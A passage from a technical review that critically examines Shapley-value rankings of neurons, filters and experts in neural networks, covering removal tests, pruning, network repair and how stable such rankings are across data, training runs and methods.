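The random control is easy to beat. A random draw of 20 filters has about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the top 20, so almost any informative ranking would do better. The 100 highest-ranked filters also tend to be in the early layers, which have fewer filters than the later ones. Drawing the random filters from the same layers would be a fairer test.

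The accuracy lost by removing a group of filters doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy that group supplies, so the table doesn't show that 20 filters supply nearly all of it. Switching off a random tenth of the filters also ruins the accuracy, and a random tenth contains only two of the top 20 on average. If one divided all the filters at random into ten equal groups, removing any one group would lower accuracy by nearly all of the 74 percentage points, and the ten losses would add up to several times the network's accuracy.

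Removing the 30 highest-ranked filters still ruined the performance of the SqueezeNet that Ghorbani and Zou trained with dropout, even though the network could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked, without much harm.

### Filters for a single class

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one class of photograph, using recall for that class as the payoff. They set aside the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced recall for each of the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Ranking filters by the size of their weights, the size of their responses, or the loss from removing each one alone was less effective.

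Some of these filters were easy to interpret. One filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. One filter for dumbbells responded to dumbbell shapes, and another responded to people with visible arms, probably because arms often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

A drop in recall for one class is more informative than a general drop in accuracy, because it shows that the network still works for the other classes. However, the stable overall accuracy is less surprising given that Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the filters that contributed most to it. They also used only 25 photographs per class to compute the values and 25 to test, so each test photograph changes the recall for its class by 4 percentage points.

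### Repairing a network by removing filters

A filter with a negative Shapley value lowers the payoff on average, so removing it may improve the network. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on the SqueezeNet that classifies faces by gender. They computed the values on half of the PPB photographs, switched off the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent for black women and from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent on average. Accuracy on the original test faces fell slightly.

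If PPB's four groups are equally large, as Ghorbani and Zou describe them, the gain of 27.2 points for black women accounts for the entire 6.8-point average gain. Accuracy for white women also rose substantially, so accuracy for men must have fallen. The repair may therefore have worked partly by making the network predict "female" more often. Moving the classification threshold could have a similar effect, but Ghorbani and Zou do not report trying it.

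The other repair was meant to protect Inception-v3 from attacks. An algorithm altered each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. Switching off the 16 filters with the highest Shapley values for the attack payoff reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 74 to 67 per cent.

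Ghorbani and Zou caution that turning off the filters would not stop an attacker who knows which ones are off and designs a new attack on the modified network. However, attacks designed on other networks became less successful, by 37 per cent on average.

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, tested a related defence against attacks designed to defeat it. Their method runs the network once to get a provisional class, then runs it again with only that class's top-ranked neurons active in one late layer. It improved accuracy against these attacks by 1.5 per cent on average, compared with 2.6 to 4.9 per cent on a standard benchmark. They did not use Shapley values, and their networks were already trained to resist attacks, so their results do not measure how well Ghorbani and Zou's repair would withstand such attacks. But the small gains suggest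 that a defence's success against the original attack is a poor guide to how it will perform against a new one.

### Shapley values against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their ranking with conductance, the gradient-based score from the previous section.

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousel recall after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
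| Carousel recall after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| PPB accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs after that | 67% | 53.2% |

The PPB repair with conductance also took many more filters, 105 in all.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to conductance. To rank filters for overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou averaged conductance over only 100 photographs, which can cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's thousand classes. They used 25,000 photographs for the Shapley estimates. But in the carousel test, both methods used 25 photographs, and the gap between them was still large.

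The methods also had different targets. Conductance measures a filter's effect on the network's output, whereas the Shapley payoff was the same accuracy or success rate that the test then measured. Accuracy changes in jumps, so a gradient method can't use it directly. Ghorbani and Zou reasonably count the ability to use such payoffs as an advantage of Shapley values, but the difference in targets makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from averaging over coalitions and how much from the choice of payoff.

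### Digit classifiers, language experts and generated faces

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* reports removal tests on three other kinds of network. The simplest were digit classifiers with a hidden layer of 200 neurons. The researchers trained some with an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights and others without a penalty. They then switched off either the 40 highest-ranked neurons or the other 160.

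| Training | Top 40 off | Other 160 off |
|---|---|---|
| With L1 or L2 penalty | Accuracy falls to chance | No effect |
| Without penalty | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight fall |

Removing the top 40 neurons tests whether they are necessary, and switching off the other 160 tests whether the top 40 are sufficient. In the networks without a penalty, the top 40 were nearly sufficient but only partly necessary, since the remaining neurons still reached 50 per cent accuracy without them, well above the chance level of about 10 per cent.

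The researchers ranked the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral on simple arithmetic and tested the ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The full model solved about 65 per cent of the problems. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered it by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly.

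Testing on a different kind of problem is more demanding, because the ranking has to carry over. But the researchers report no random removals for comparison, and 40 experts are 16 per cent of the total. When Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, removed a random 20 per cent of the experts from another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96 to 61 per cent. Removing any 40 of Mixtral's experts would probably have lowered accuracy, though perhaps not to zero.

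For the face generator, the researchers grouped filters whose contributions to the pixels were correlated, then switched off one group at a time. Without a group for brown hair, the network produced blond people, and without a group for blond hair it produced brunettes. Removing a group for teeth changed open smiles into closed ones. When the researchers removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

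These are a few chosen examples with no random control. They are still a more specific check than a fall in accuracy, because the pixel contributions predict which part of the image should change.

### Pruning the lowest-ranked units

A ranking used for pruning should put dispensable units at the bottom. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, compared several rankings by deleting the units of one layer one at a time, lowest-ranked first. The table shows the average increase in test loss, a measure of the network's error, for image classifiers trained on two datasets. A smaller increase is better.

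| Ranking | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Size of weights | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Size of gradient | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| How often the unit is active | 0.30 | 0.56 |

On CIFAR-10, the four simpler scores were hardly better than a random order, and one was worse. The Shapley ranking clearly beat them all. Ancona and colleagues ranked each unit by its average Shapley value over the images plus twice the standard deviation, which protects units that help a lot on some images and do harm on others. They found that this worked much better than the average alone, so the adjustment may account for part of the Shapley ranking's lead.

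Networks were also pruned using scores computed from only 100 set-aside images, with no further training. The Shapley ranking preserved accuracy best in all four experiments, while the second-best method varied. Its advantage shrank as the pruned networks were retrained on more data, because retraining makes up for poor choices of which neurons to remove.

Results after retraining are therefore weak evidence about a ranking. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) reports small, accurate image networks, but each was retrained after pruning, and the paper presents the best result from three ways of estimating the Shapley values.

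Ancona and colleagues computed the Shapley values of the 4,096 hidden units in an untrained network with random weights, then deleted every unit with a negative value. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from about 10 to 50 per cent in the best of five attempts.

*Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that Shapley values may be more useful for pruning larger parts of a network. Several studies of language models now treat whole layers as players. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses each layer's Shapley value to decide how heavily to prune it. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), Ding, Tong and colleagues remove the lowest-ranked layers completely. They train a small network to predict how well the model would perform with any set of layers, and estimate the Shapley values from those predictions.

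Ding and colleagues compared their method with SLEB, which removes layers one after another, on three models and three collections of text. With nine layers removed, the models pruned by their method predicted the text better in all nine comparisons. With twelve removed, they did better in six. In the worst case, their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 305, compared with 127 for SLEB.

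Zhang prunes experts with a "Shapley-style" score based on how often the model selects experts together. Zhang does not switch off any experts to compute this score, so it does not measure their contributions to accuracy. After this method removed 20 per cent of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model averaged 82.4 on seven tasks. It averaged the same with the strongest rival method, EASY-EP, and 50.4 with random removal.

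Zhang's method easily beat random removal in this experiment, but its advantage over EASY-EP, a stronger rival, was less clear. At 40 per cent, it led EASY-EP by 81.3 to 79.1. Nearly all of that lead came from one set of difficult science questions, on which the pruned model scored 9 points higher than the full one. On the other six tasks, Zhang's method averaged 83.6 and EASY-EP 83.4.

### Scoring and testing with the same rule

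A network's failure without its top-ranked units may not show that those units are the most important, in part because the test often repeats the calculation used to rank them. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, hold the output of each removed filter at its mean and measure the network's accuracy, both to compute the Shapley values and to test them.

If filters did not interact, the loss from removing 20 of them would equal the sum of their Shapley values. Removing the top 20 would then do at least as much damage as removing any other 20, and the test could fail only if the estimates were poor. Real filters interact, so passing the test is an achievement. But the test puts rival scores based on a different payoff or absence rule at a disadvantage.

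Testing on new images, as Ghorbani and Zou did, rules out a ranking that fits only the images used to compute it, but the test still depends on the absence rule. To avoid this, an analyst could compute the values with mean replacement, then run the test by substituting activations from other images for those of the removed neurons. Neither Ghorbani and Zou nor *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* reports such a test. The Mixtral experiment is more independent than the others because it changed the task.

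For pruning, using the same rule is an advantage, because the scores should measure the effect of deleting units.

### Removing several units at once

The removal test measures the loss from removing one particular group of units, while Shapley values average over coalitions, so the two can disagree when units are redundant. In the earlier example $y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.6\,h_3$, the top two units by Shapley value are $h_3$ and one of the redundant pair, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Removing those top two lowers $y$ by 0.6, while removing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lowers it by 1.

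Ding and colleagues found a similar case among the layers of a language model. Layer 27 was the least harmful to remove alone, followed by layers 10 and 11. Yet removing layers 10 and 11 together did less harm (perplexity 15.43) than removing layers 27 and 10 (15.45). Removing layer 27 first and then retesting the remaining layers did not lead to the better pair. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the least harmful group to remove may not include the layer that is least harmful to remove alone.

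Adamczewski and colleagues measured how much this matters in two small layers of a digit classifier. They found the best groups of one to five filters to keep and to remove, then gave each ranking a higher score the more its own selections overlapped with these groups. They could not compute exact Shapley values for the larger layer, so they estimated them by permutation sampling.

| Ranking | Keep, 10 filters | Remove, 10 filters | Keep, 20 filters | Remove, 20 filters |
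|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one filter at a time | 0.702 | 0.916 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| Shapley value | 0.688 | 0.944 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| Best possible ranking | 0.874 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.740 |

The Shapley ranking is the best available in three of the four columns, but removing one filter at a time was slightly better at choosing which of the 10 filters to keep. Adamczewski and colleagues conclude that the Shapley ranking is the best overall. Even the best possible ranking scores below 1 in three columns, because no fixed order can match the best group of every size.

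Keeping only the top units, as in the digit classifiers with 200 neurons, helps expose redundancy. An analyst who wants to find the group whose removal does the most damage can search for groups directly, for example with learned masks. If the claim is only that the network cannot work without a certain group, the removal test supports it without assumptions about the group's individual members.

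### A missing function or a broken network

A network can also fail because the replacement values disturb the units that remain. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing neurons changes how untouched attention heads behave. After random removal of 30 or 70 per cent of the neurons, the heads concentrated on fewer positions in the text, although removing 50 per cent had the opposite effect. In another test that removed 30 per cent of the neurons by weight size, the overall spread of attention looked almost normal, but heads that should have attended to the correct name in a sentence attended to the wrong one.

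The risk is greatest for units in early layers, because all later layers depend on their output. A computer can't calculate without its power supply, even though the power supply does no arithmetic. One expert in Mixtral's first layer may be similar. Removing it lowered average accuracy on nine unrelated tasks by 16 per cent, so it probably does something general that all nine need.

Specific effects are harder to explain as general damage to the network. Removing the zebra filters, for example, left overall accuracy intact. The improvements in the untrained network and in the classification of black women's faces are also hard to explain this way. A further check would be to replace each filter's output with its activations on other images instead of a constant.

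Retraining a network without the removed units is less helpful for judging whether the original network relied on them. If accuracy recovers, the units were not indispensable, but the original network may still have used them, since other units may have learned to replace them during retraining.

The objection does not apply when a network still performs well with only its highest-ranked neurons. In the digit classifiers trained with a weight penalty, the researchers set all but the top 40 of the 200 neurons to zero, and accuracy did not change. The zeros cannot have done much harm, so the remaining 40 neurons must have been enough for the task.

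## How stable neuron rankings are across data, networks and methods

A neuron ranking can differ between datasets because the network relies on different neurons for each, or because the estimates are noisy, in which case more sampling would make the rankings more similar. A low correlation between rankings can have either cause, and some measures give a low correlation even when nothing important has changed.

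### Measuring agreement

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of units. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of units that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A Kendall correlation of 0.8 therefore means that 90 per cent of the pairs are in the same order. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

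Weighted Kendall correlation gives more weight to pairs near the top of the ranking. A pair with ranks $r$ and $s$ commonly gets the weight $1/r + 1/s$.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked units that two rankings have in common. Some researchers, including Yuan and colleagues in their membership score, instead report the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both lists. If two top-100 lists share 80 units, they contain 120 distinct units, so the top-100 overlap is 0.8 and the Jaccard overlap is 80/120, or 0.67.

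These measures can give conflicting results when most neurons have Shapley values near zero. Suppose ten neurons have values of 10, 6, 0.08, 0.07 and so on down to 0.01. In one repetition, noise reverses the order of the last eight neurons, but no value changes by more than 0.07. In another, the top two neurons exchange values with the third and fourth, so two different neurons account for nearly all of the total Shapley value.

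| Measure | Last eight reversed | Top two replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Kendall | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation of the values | 1.00 | −0.22 |

Spearman's correlation is low after the trivial change and high after the drastic one, because both neurons have values near zero in 28 of the 45 pairs. Weighting the pairs helps, but the trivial change still lowers the correlation more, since the weights depend on a neuron's position in the list and not on its value. The problem gets worse in larger layers. If the same replacement happened among 1,000 neurons, Spearman's correlation would be above 0.9999.

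Top-$k$ overlap and the Pearson correlation give the sensible answer here, but both have weaknesses. Top-$k$ overlap can drop sharply when several nearly equal units lie on either side of the cut-off, and a single very large value can dominate the Pearson correlation. The overlap expected by chance also depends on $k$. Two random sets of 100 filters from Inception-v3's 17,216 would share about 0.6 per cent of their filters on average, whereas two random sets that each contain 30 per cent of the filters would share about 30 per cent. It is therefore best to report the overlap for several values of $k$, along with one correlation for the whole list.

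### Filters for accuracy and filters for an attack

In Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou found a rank correlation of 0.3 between filters' Shapley values for accuracy and their Shapley values for the attack payoff. They take this as a sign that the filters interact differently on attacked images than on clean ones. They do not specify which rank correlation they used.

This interpretation is doubtful because the attack payoff subtracts accuracy. A filter's attack value is therefore $T - A$, where $T$ is its value for the success rate alone and $A$ is its value for accuracy. If $T$ and $A$ have the same standard deviation across filters, the Pearson correlation between $T - A$ and $A$ cannot be positive. If the standard deviation of $T$ is twice that of $A$, a Pearson correlation of 0.3 between $T - A$ and $A$ implies a correlation of 0.72 between $T$ and $A$.

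Rank correlations need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the filters that matter for accuracy and for the attacker's success could overlap much more than 0.3 suggests. Such overlap would be unsurprising, because an attacker who wants the network to answer "zebra" needs it to still be able to produce that answer. Correlating the filters' values for accuracy with their values for the success rate alone would show whether the overlap is larger.

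Noise probably lowers the correlation as well. Each recorded drop comes from only 128 images, so it is a multiple of 0.78 percentage points, while the average filter's value is about 0.004 points. With the 3,000 random orders that Ghorbani and Zou report, truncation leaves roughly 260 real measurements per filter. If those measurements have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is about 0.005 points, as large as the average value. Most filters' ranks would then be close to random.

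Repeating each estimate shows how much noise lowers a correlation. Suppose two independent estimates for accuracy correlate at $r_{AA}$, and two for the attack correlate at $r_{BB}$. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}.$$

If both repeat correlations were 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.5 after correcting for measurement error. The correction formula applies to Pearson correlations with independent errors and is only a rough guide for ranks. Agreement between two samplers was 0.988 on SqueezeNet, but this figure does not apply to Inception-v3 because SqueezeNet had fewer filters and far more samples for each.

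The top filters for a single class, such as zebras, are more common in Inception-v3's deeper layers, unlike the top filters for overall accuracy. This fits the usual view that early layers detect general features and later ones respond to particular objects. But the class rankings exclude the top 20 per cent of filters for overall accuracy, and that exclusion alone would have shifted the rankings towards the deeper layers.

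### Experts across tasks, neurons across digits

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, the Shapley values of Mixtral's experts agreed across all nine tasks in layers 0 to 5, but much less between domains in later layers. One first-layer expert mattered in every domain, and removing all the others in that layer barely affected performance. That expert may account for much of the early agreement. If 47 of the 48 experts in layers 0 to 5 had unrelated values on two tasks, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other had a value of 16 on both, the Pearson correlation would still be 0.84. Recomputing the correlations without the dominant expert would show whether the other early experts are general-purpose too.

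If the researchers used the same 1,000 random orders for every task, the sampling errors would also be correlated. An expert that was by chance switched off while most of the model was still working would get too much credit on all nine tasks. This would raise correlations throughout the model, so the low correlations between domains in the later layers are the more convincing part of the result.

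Differences in question or answer format could also explain those low correlations. The five language tasks asked the same question about sentences in different languages, and addition and subtraction both required long numbers as answers. An expert may therefore have similar values within a domain because it handles the format those tasks share. One could check this by asking for a capital city and a language in the same format and seeing whether the experts' values become more similar.

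The average value of each layer also varied by domain. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers. Recalling capital cities relied mostly on the first and last layers and very little on the middle ones. Identifying languages depended mainly on the first few layers and moderately on the middle ones. Averaging eight experts per layer reduces the noise, so these patterns are more reliable than the ranking of individual experts.

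The same researchers correlated neurons' values for the ten digits in a classifier with 50 hidden neurons. The strongest positive correlations were between digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, or 3 and 8. A neuron that only distinguishes 4 from 9 should help with one digit and hurt with the other, producing a negative correlation. The positive correlations therefore suggest that some neurons detect shapes that both digits share.

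Training also affects how much digits share neurons. In networks of 100 neurons trained with a penalty on large weights, a few hub neurons contributed to many digits. Without the penalty, contributions were more even, and some neurons helped with certain digits while harming others. A low correlation between two tasks in one network is therefore weak evidence that the tasks require different computations in general.

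### Shifting the input range

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and each neuron adds up the curves that lead into it. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* introduces ShapKAN, which ranks a KAN's neurons by Shapley value. The researchers compared it with the standard KAN score, which measures the size of the curves entering and leaving a neuron.

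They trained KANs with five hidden neurons to reproduce four formulas from inputs between −1 and 1. They then computed both scores separately on data from the full range, its negative half and its positive half. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of neurons 0 to 4 for a formula with a sharp transition, $\tanh\bigl(5(x_1^4 + x_2^4 + x_3^4 - 1)\bigr)$.

| Input range | ShapKAN | Curve size |
|---|---|---|
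| −1 to 1 | 62, 7, 1, 7, 23 | 29, 19, 21, 21, 9 |
| −1 to 0 | 45, 12, 12, 14, 18 | 53, 25, 15, 16, 26 |
| 0 to 1 | 59, 6, 9, 4, 22 | 40, 31, 47, 46, 9 |

Neurons 0 and 4 had the highest Shapley values on all three ranges. The same was true of the other formulas, each of which had the same two neurons at the top, in the same order, on every range. The order of the remaining three neurons changed for three of the four formulas. By curve size, even the top neuron changed for three of the four. (The curve sizes sum to well over 100 on the half ranges, so their ranks are comparable between ranges but their magnitudes are not.)

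This supports the narrower claim that the leading neurons were stable, but "shift-invariant" is too strong. For the formula $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2^2)$, one neuron's share of the credit fell from 15 per cent on the full range to 3 per cent on the negative half. The top two neurons are the same in both rankings, but Spearman's correlation between the rankings is 0.67.

Some of that change may be real. The sine in this formula is negative on one half of the range and positive on the other, so a neuron that helps to produce its positive part should matter less on negative inputs, and its score should change accordingly. The product $x_1 x_2$, another of the four formulas, is a better test of instability because it takes the same values on both halves. On that formula, ShapKAN ranked all five neurons identically on the two halves, but so did curve size.

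ShapKAN's scores can also change when the network's function does not. If one neuron's outgoing curve rises by 1 everywhere and another's falls by 1, their sum stays the same. But ShapKAN removes a neuron by leaving out its outgoing curve, so the change moves credit from one neuron to the other. Zero ablation has the same problem with a neuron that always outputs 5.

The advantage of Shapley values over curve size may also have little to do with averaging over coalitions. The payoff in the paper is the network's average output, and in a KAN with one hidden layer, the output is the sum of the neurons' outgoing curves. Each neuron would then add the same amount to every coalition, so the change in payoff from removing it alone would equal its Shapley value. But the researchers report sampling errors that shrink as they sample more neuron orders. There would be no sampling error if each neuron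 always added the same amount, so their experiments may have used a different payoff.

Each experiment was repeated 50 times. Many of the standard deviations are only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and each neuron kept roughly the same score across runs. This would be very unlikely if every run had started from new random weights, so the runs probably used new data with the same trained network. The results therefore show how stable the scores are when the data changes, and give little evidence about retraining.

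### Comparing neurons in different networks

Neuron 17 in one network does not naturally correspond to neuron 17 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but swaps their Shapley values. The random starting weights largely determine which neuron computes what. Matching neurons by number across two separately trained networks would therefore give a correlation near zero between their Shapley values, even if both networks worked in the same way.

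Comparing neurons directly makes sense between checkpoints of one training run, or between a network and its fine-tuned copy, because most neurons keep their roles. Sun and colleagues relied on this when they compared a network's DeepSHAP scores before and after an attacker added a backdoor.

To compare two separately trained networks, an analyst can run the same images through both and match the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly. The matching is often imperfect. For example, one network may have a single stripe detector with a Shapley value of 4, while the other has two identical ones with values of 2 each. Matching the single neuron to one of the pair would wrongly suggest that stripes are half as important in the second network.

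An analyst can also compare networks without matching their neurons, by looking at how much of the credit goes to the highest-ranked neurons or how credit is distributed across layers. These comparisons reveal less than a good matching would, because two networks with very similar distributions of credit can use their neurons for different things.

### Dropout, penalties and the spread of credit

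*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* measures the spread of credit with an index of distributed computation. If neuron $i$ of $N$ has the Shapley value $\phi_i$, the index is

$$D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}.$$

The index is 1 if all the neurons have values of equal size and 0 if one neuron has all the credit. Squaring the values stops positive and negative ones from cancelling but gives large values more influence. For neurons with values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the index is 0.59, compared with 0.88 without squaring.

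The researchers trained digit classifiers with 5 to 200 hidden neurons, ten times for each setting. The index fell as the networks grew. Networks trained with an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights had a lower index at every size, and theirs fell further. The digit 9 had the highest index, and 1, which is little more than a straight line, had the lowest.

The effect of network size is partly due to the formula. If $k$ neurons share the credit equally and the rest have none, the index is $\log k / \log N$. With 20 such neurons, it is 0.81 in a layer of 40 and 0.57 in a layer of 200. $N^D$ is easier to compare because it gives an effective number of neurons, which is 20 in both cases. The comparison between penalised and unpenalised networks of the same size does not have this problem.

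Sampling noise can also raise the index. If two of 200 neurons have values of 10 and the rest have values of zero, the index is 0.13. If the estimates for the other 198 have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the index rises to about 0.62, because the squares of these small errors add up to about as much as the squares of the two large values. Comparisons between networks should therefore use equally precise estimates.

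Ghorbani and Zou expected dropout, which switched off each filter half the time during training, to make the filters more independent. The SqueezeNet they trained this way had Shapley values closer to zero than those of the normal one, and its accuracy was 95.0 per cent instead of 98.0.

The values sum to about 38 points in the normal network and 35 with dropout, counted from the 60 per cent that the network would get by always choosing the more common gender. Since the totals are similar, the narrower distribution with dropout means that fewer filters have large positive or negative values, not that credit is concentrated in a few filters. This fits Ghorbani and Zou's explanation that dropout encourages redundancy, because redundant filters share their credit.

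However, with only one network of each type, the difference could partly be due to the random starting weights. The digit experiment is stronger evidence that the training method affects how credit is distributed, because it included ten trainings per setting.

### Retraining the same network

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, tested how retraining changes a ranking of input features. Input features are easier to track than neurons because they stay the same from one network to the next. The networks used the levels of proteins and other molecules in human lung cells to predict whether the cells were infected with influenza. Each type of molecule had its own sub-network, and later layers combined the results. The researchers ranked the molecules by average absolute DeepSHAP score.

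Ten networks were trained for each setting, with different random starting weights and random dropout. Some of the molecules with the best average ranks were in the top 1 per cent in one run and near the middle in another. Other molecules usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally ranked high, so a researcher who had trained only one network might have reported them as important.

Claborne and colleagues then added up to 4,000 random features to the data on metabolites, which are small molecules such as sugars. The more they added, the lower the weighted Kendall correlation was between the original features' rankings with and without the random features. Changing the layer sizes to compensate made the rankings more stable when the protein sub-network started with layers of 128 neurons, but less stable when it started with layers of 512.

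Where the adjustment stabilised the rankings, it also reduced the networks' accuracy on test data. The networks with fixed layer sizes kept nearly perfect accuracy while their rankings drifted. A stable ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better network, and accurate networks can have quite different rankings.

The dataset makes this likely, since it has only 60 samples but almost 5,000 proteins, and many combinations of molecules could be used to identify the infected cells. The networks may have learned different combinations, in which case the differences between their DeepSHAP rankings would be correct. Claborne and colleagues could have checked this by recomputing the scores several times for one trained network. If those rankings agreed closely, most of the variation would come from training.

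One recommendation is to compute scores for several training runs and inspect how much each feature's rank varies. This is good advice for claims about biology, where a molecule should matter in more than one network. It matters less for understanding or repairing a particular network, because the neurons in other networks do not affect how that one behaves.

### Agreement between methods

A removal test shows which of two rankings places more damaging units at the top, but it does not measure how similar the rankings are. Reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value. The two rankings must therefore differ, but their top filters could overlap a lot or a little. Two rankings can also do equally well with different units at the top, for example if two neurons are redundant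 and each ranking has a different one near the top.

How closely methods agree also depends on the layer. In the last hidden layer, the backward-pass methods usually give the exact Shapley values for a single reference, so their rankings are identical. Their rankings can differ in earlier layers.

A ranking by weight size can disagree with the Shapley ranking in any layer. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* compares the two in the digit classifiers, measuring weight size as the average absolute value of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty on large weights, the correlation was almost zero in networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number needed for the task, and rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every network size.

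The researchers suggest that weight size is a poor guide to a neuron's importance in a network with no redundant neurons, because every neuron contributes. Larger networks have redundant neurons, and a subset with large weights comes to dominate.

Another, simpler reason to distrust weight size is that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change its effect on the network. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this raises the average weight from 1 to 5.05 but leaves the Shapley value with a reference of zero unchanged. A penalty on large weights removes much of this freedom to rescale, because the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced.

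The high correlations in penalised networks may mostly reflect the difference between working and idle neurons. Suppose 160 of 200 neurons have weights and Shapley values of zero. The other 40 have weights and Shapley values that each average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the two are unrelated. The correlation between weight and Shapley value across all 200 neurons is then 0.90. Weight size would identify the idle neurons very well but be useless for ranking the working ones.

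Backward-pass methods can agree fairly well with one another. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of selecting 30 per cent of the neurons in language models: integrated gradients, another backward-pass method and a combination of the two. The selections had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with about 0.18 expected for random selections of that size.

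Some comparisons use a neuron whose role is known. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) scores a neuron by how much altering it changes how sensitive later computations are to their inputs. In GPT-2 Large, a neuron that earlier researchers had linked to predicting the word "an" scored in the top 0.2 per cent of its layer. This is a useful check on a new score, but two rankings that agree about one well-known neuron can still disagree about nearly all the others.

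The best attribution method for one network may not be the best for another. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods for attributing a network's output to pixels, using six image networks and four datasets. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the dataset, the network, and whether the researchers removed the most or the least important pixels first. It was much more consistent between checkpoints of the same training run. These results concern input features rather than neurons, but they are a reason to compare neuron-ranking methods on the network of interest instead of relying on a method's success elsewhere.

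### Finding the source of a disagreement

An analyst can find out why a ranking is unstable by changing the background data, the explained examples or the random orders, one at a time, while keeping the other two fixed. The network, the payoff, the absence rule and the choice between signed and absolute values stay fixed throughout.

1. **Coalitions.** Draw new random orders about ten times and compute the values again. The agreement between these repeats shows how reproducible the ranking is when nothing but the sampling changes.
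2. **Background.** Return to the original orders and draw new references from the same population. Reusing the orders makes much of the coalition noise cancel in the comparison.
3. **Explained data.** Restore the original background and draw new examples to explain, again from the same population.
4. **Training seed.** Train several new networks on the same data. Match their neurons before comparing rankings, or compare only the spread of credit and its distribution across layers.

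Correlations and overlaps from these steps do not add up, so they cannot divide the total disagreement between its sources. Variances can, at least approximately. Suppose the analyst wants to know which of two neurons ranks higher, and the difference between their values has these standard deviations:

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.04 |
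| Explained data | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The explained data account for about three-quarters of the variance. Using four times as many orders would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 0.46 to 0.45, while explaining four times as many examples would reduce it to 0.30. The variances add exactly only if the sources act independently. If varying all three at once gives a variance well above 0.21, the sources interact. For example, the choice of references may matter more for some explained examples than for others.

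A stability calculation also has to focus on the neurons of interest. Yuan and colleagues found that the middle of a feature ranking was less stable than its ends, so an average over all neurons can hide instability near a cut-off.

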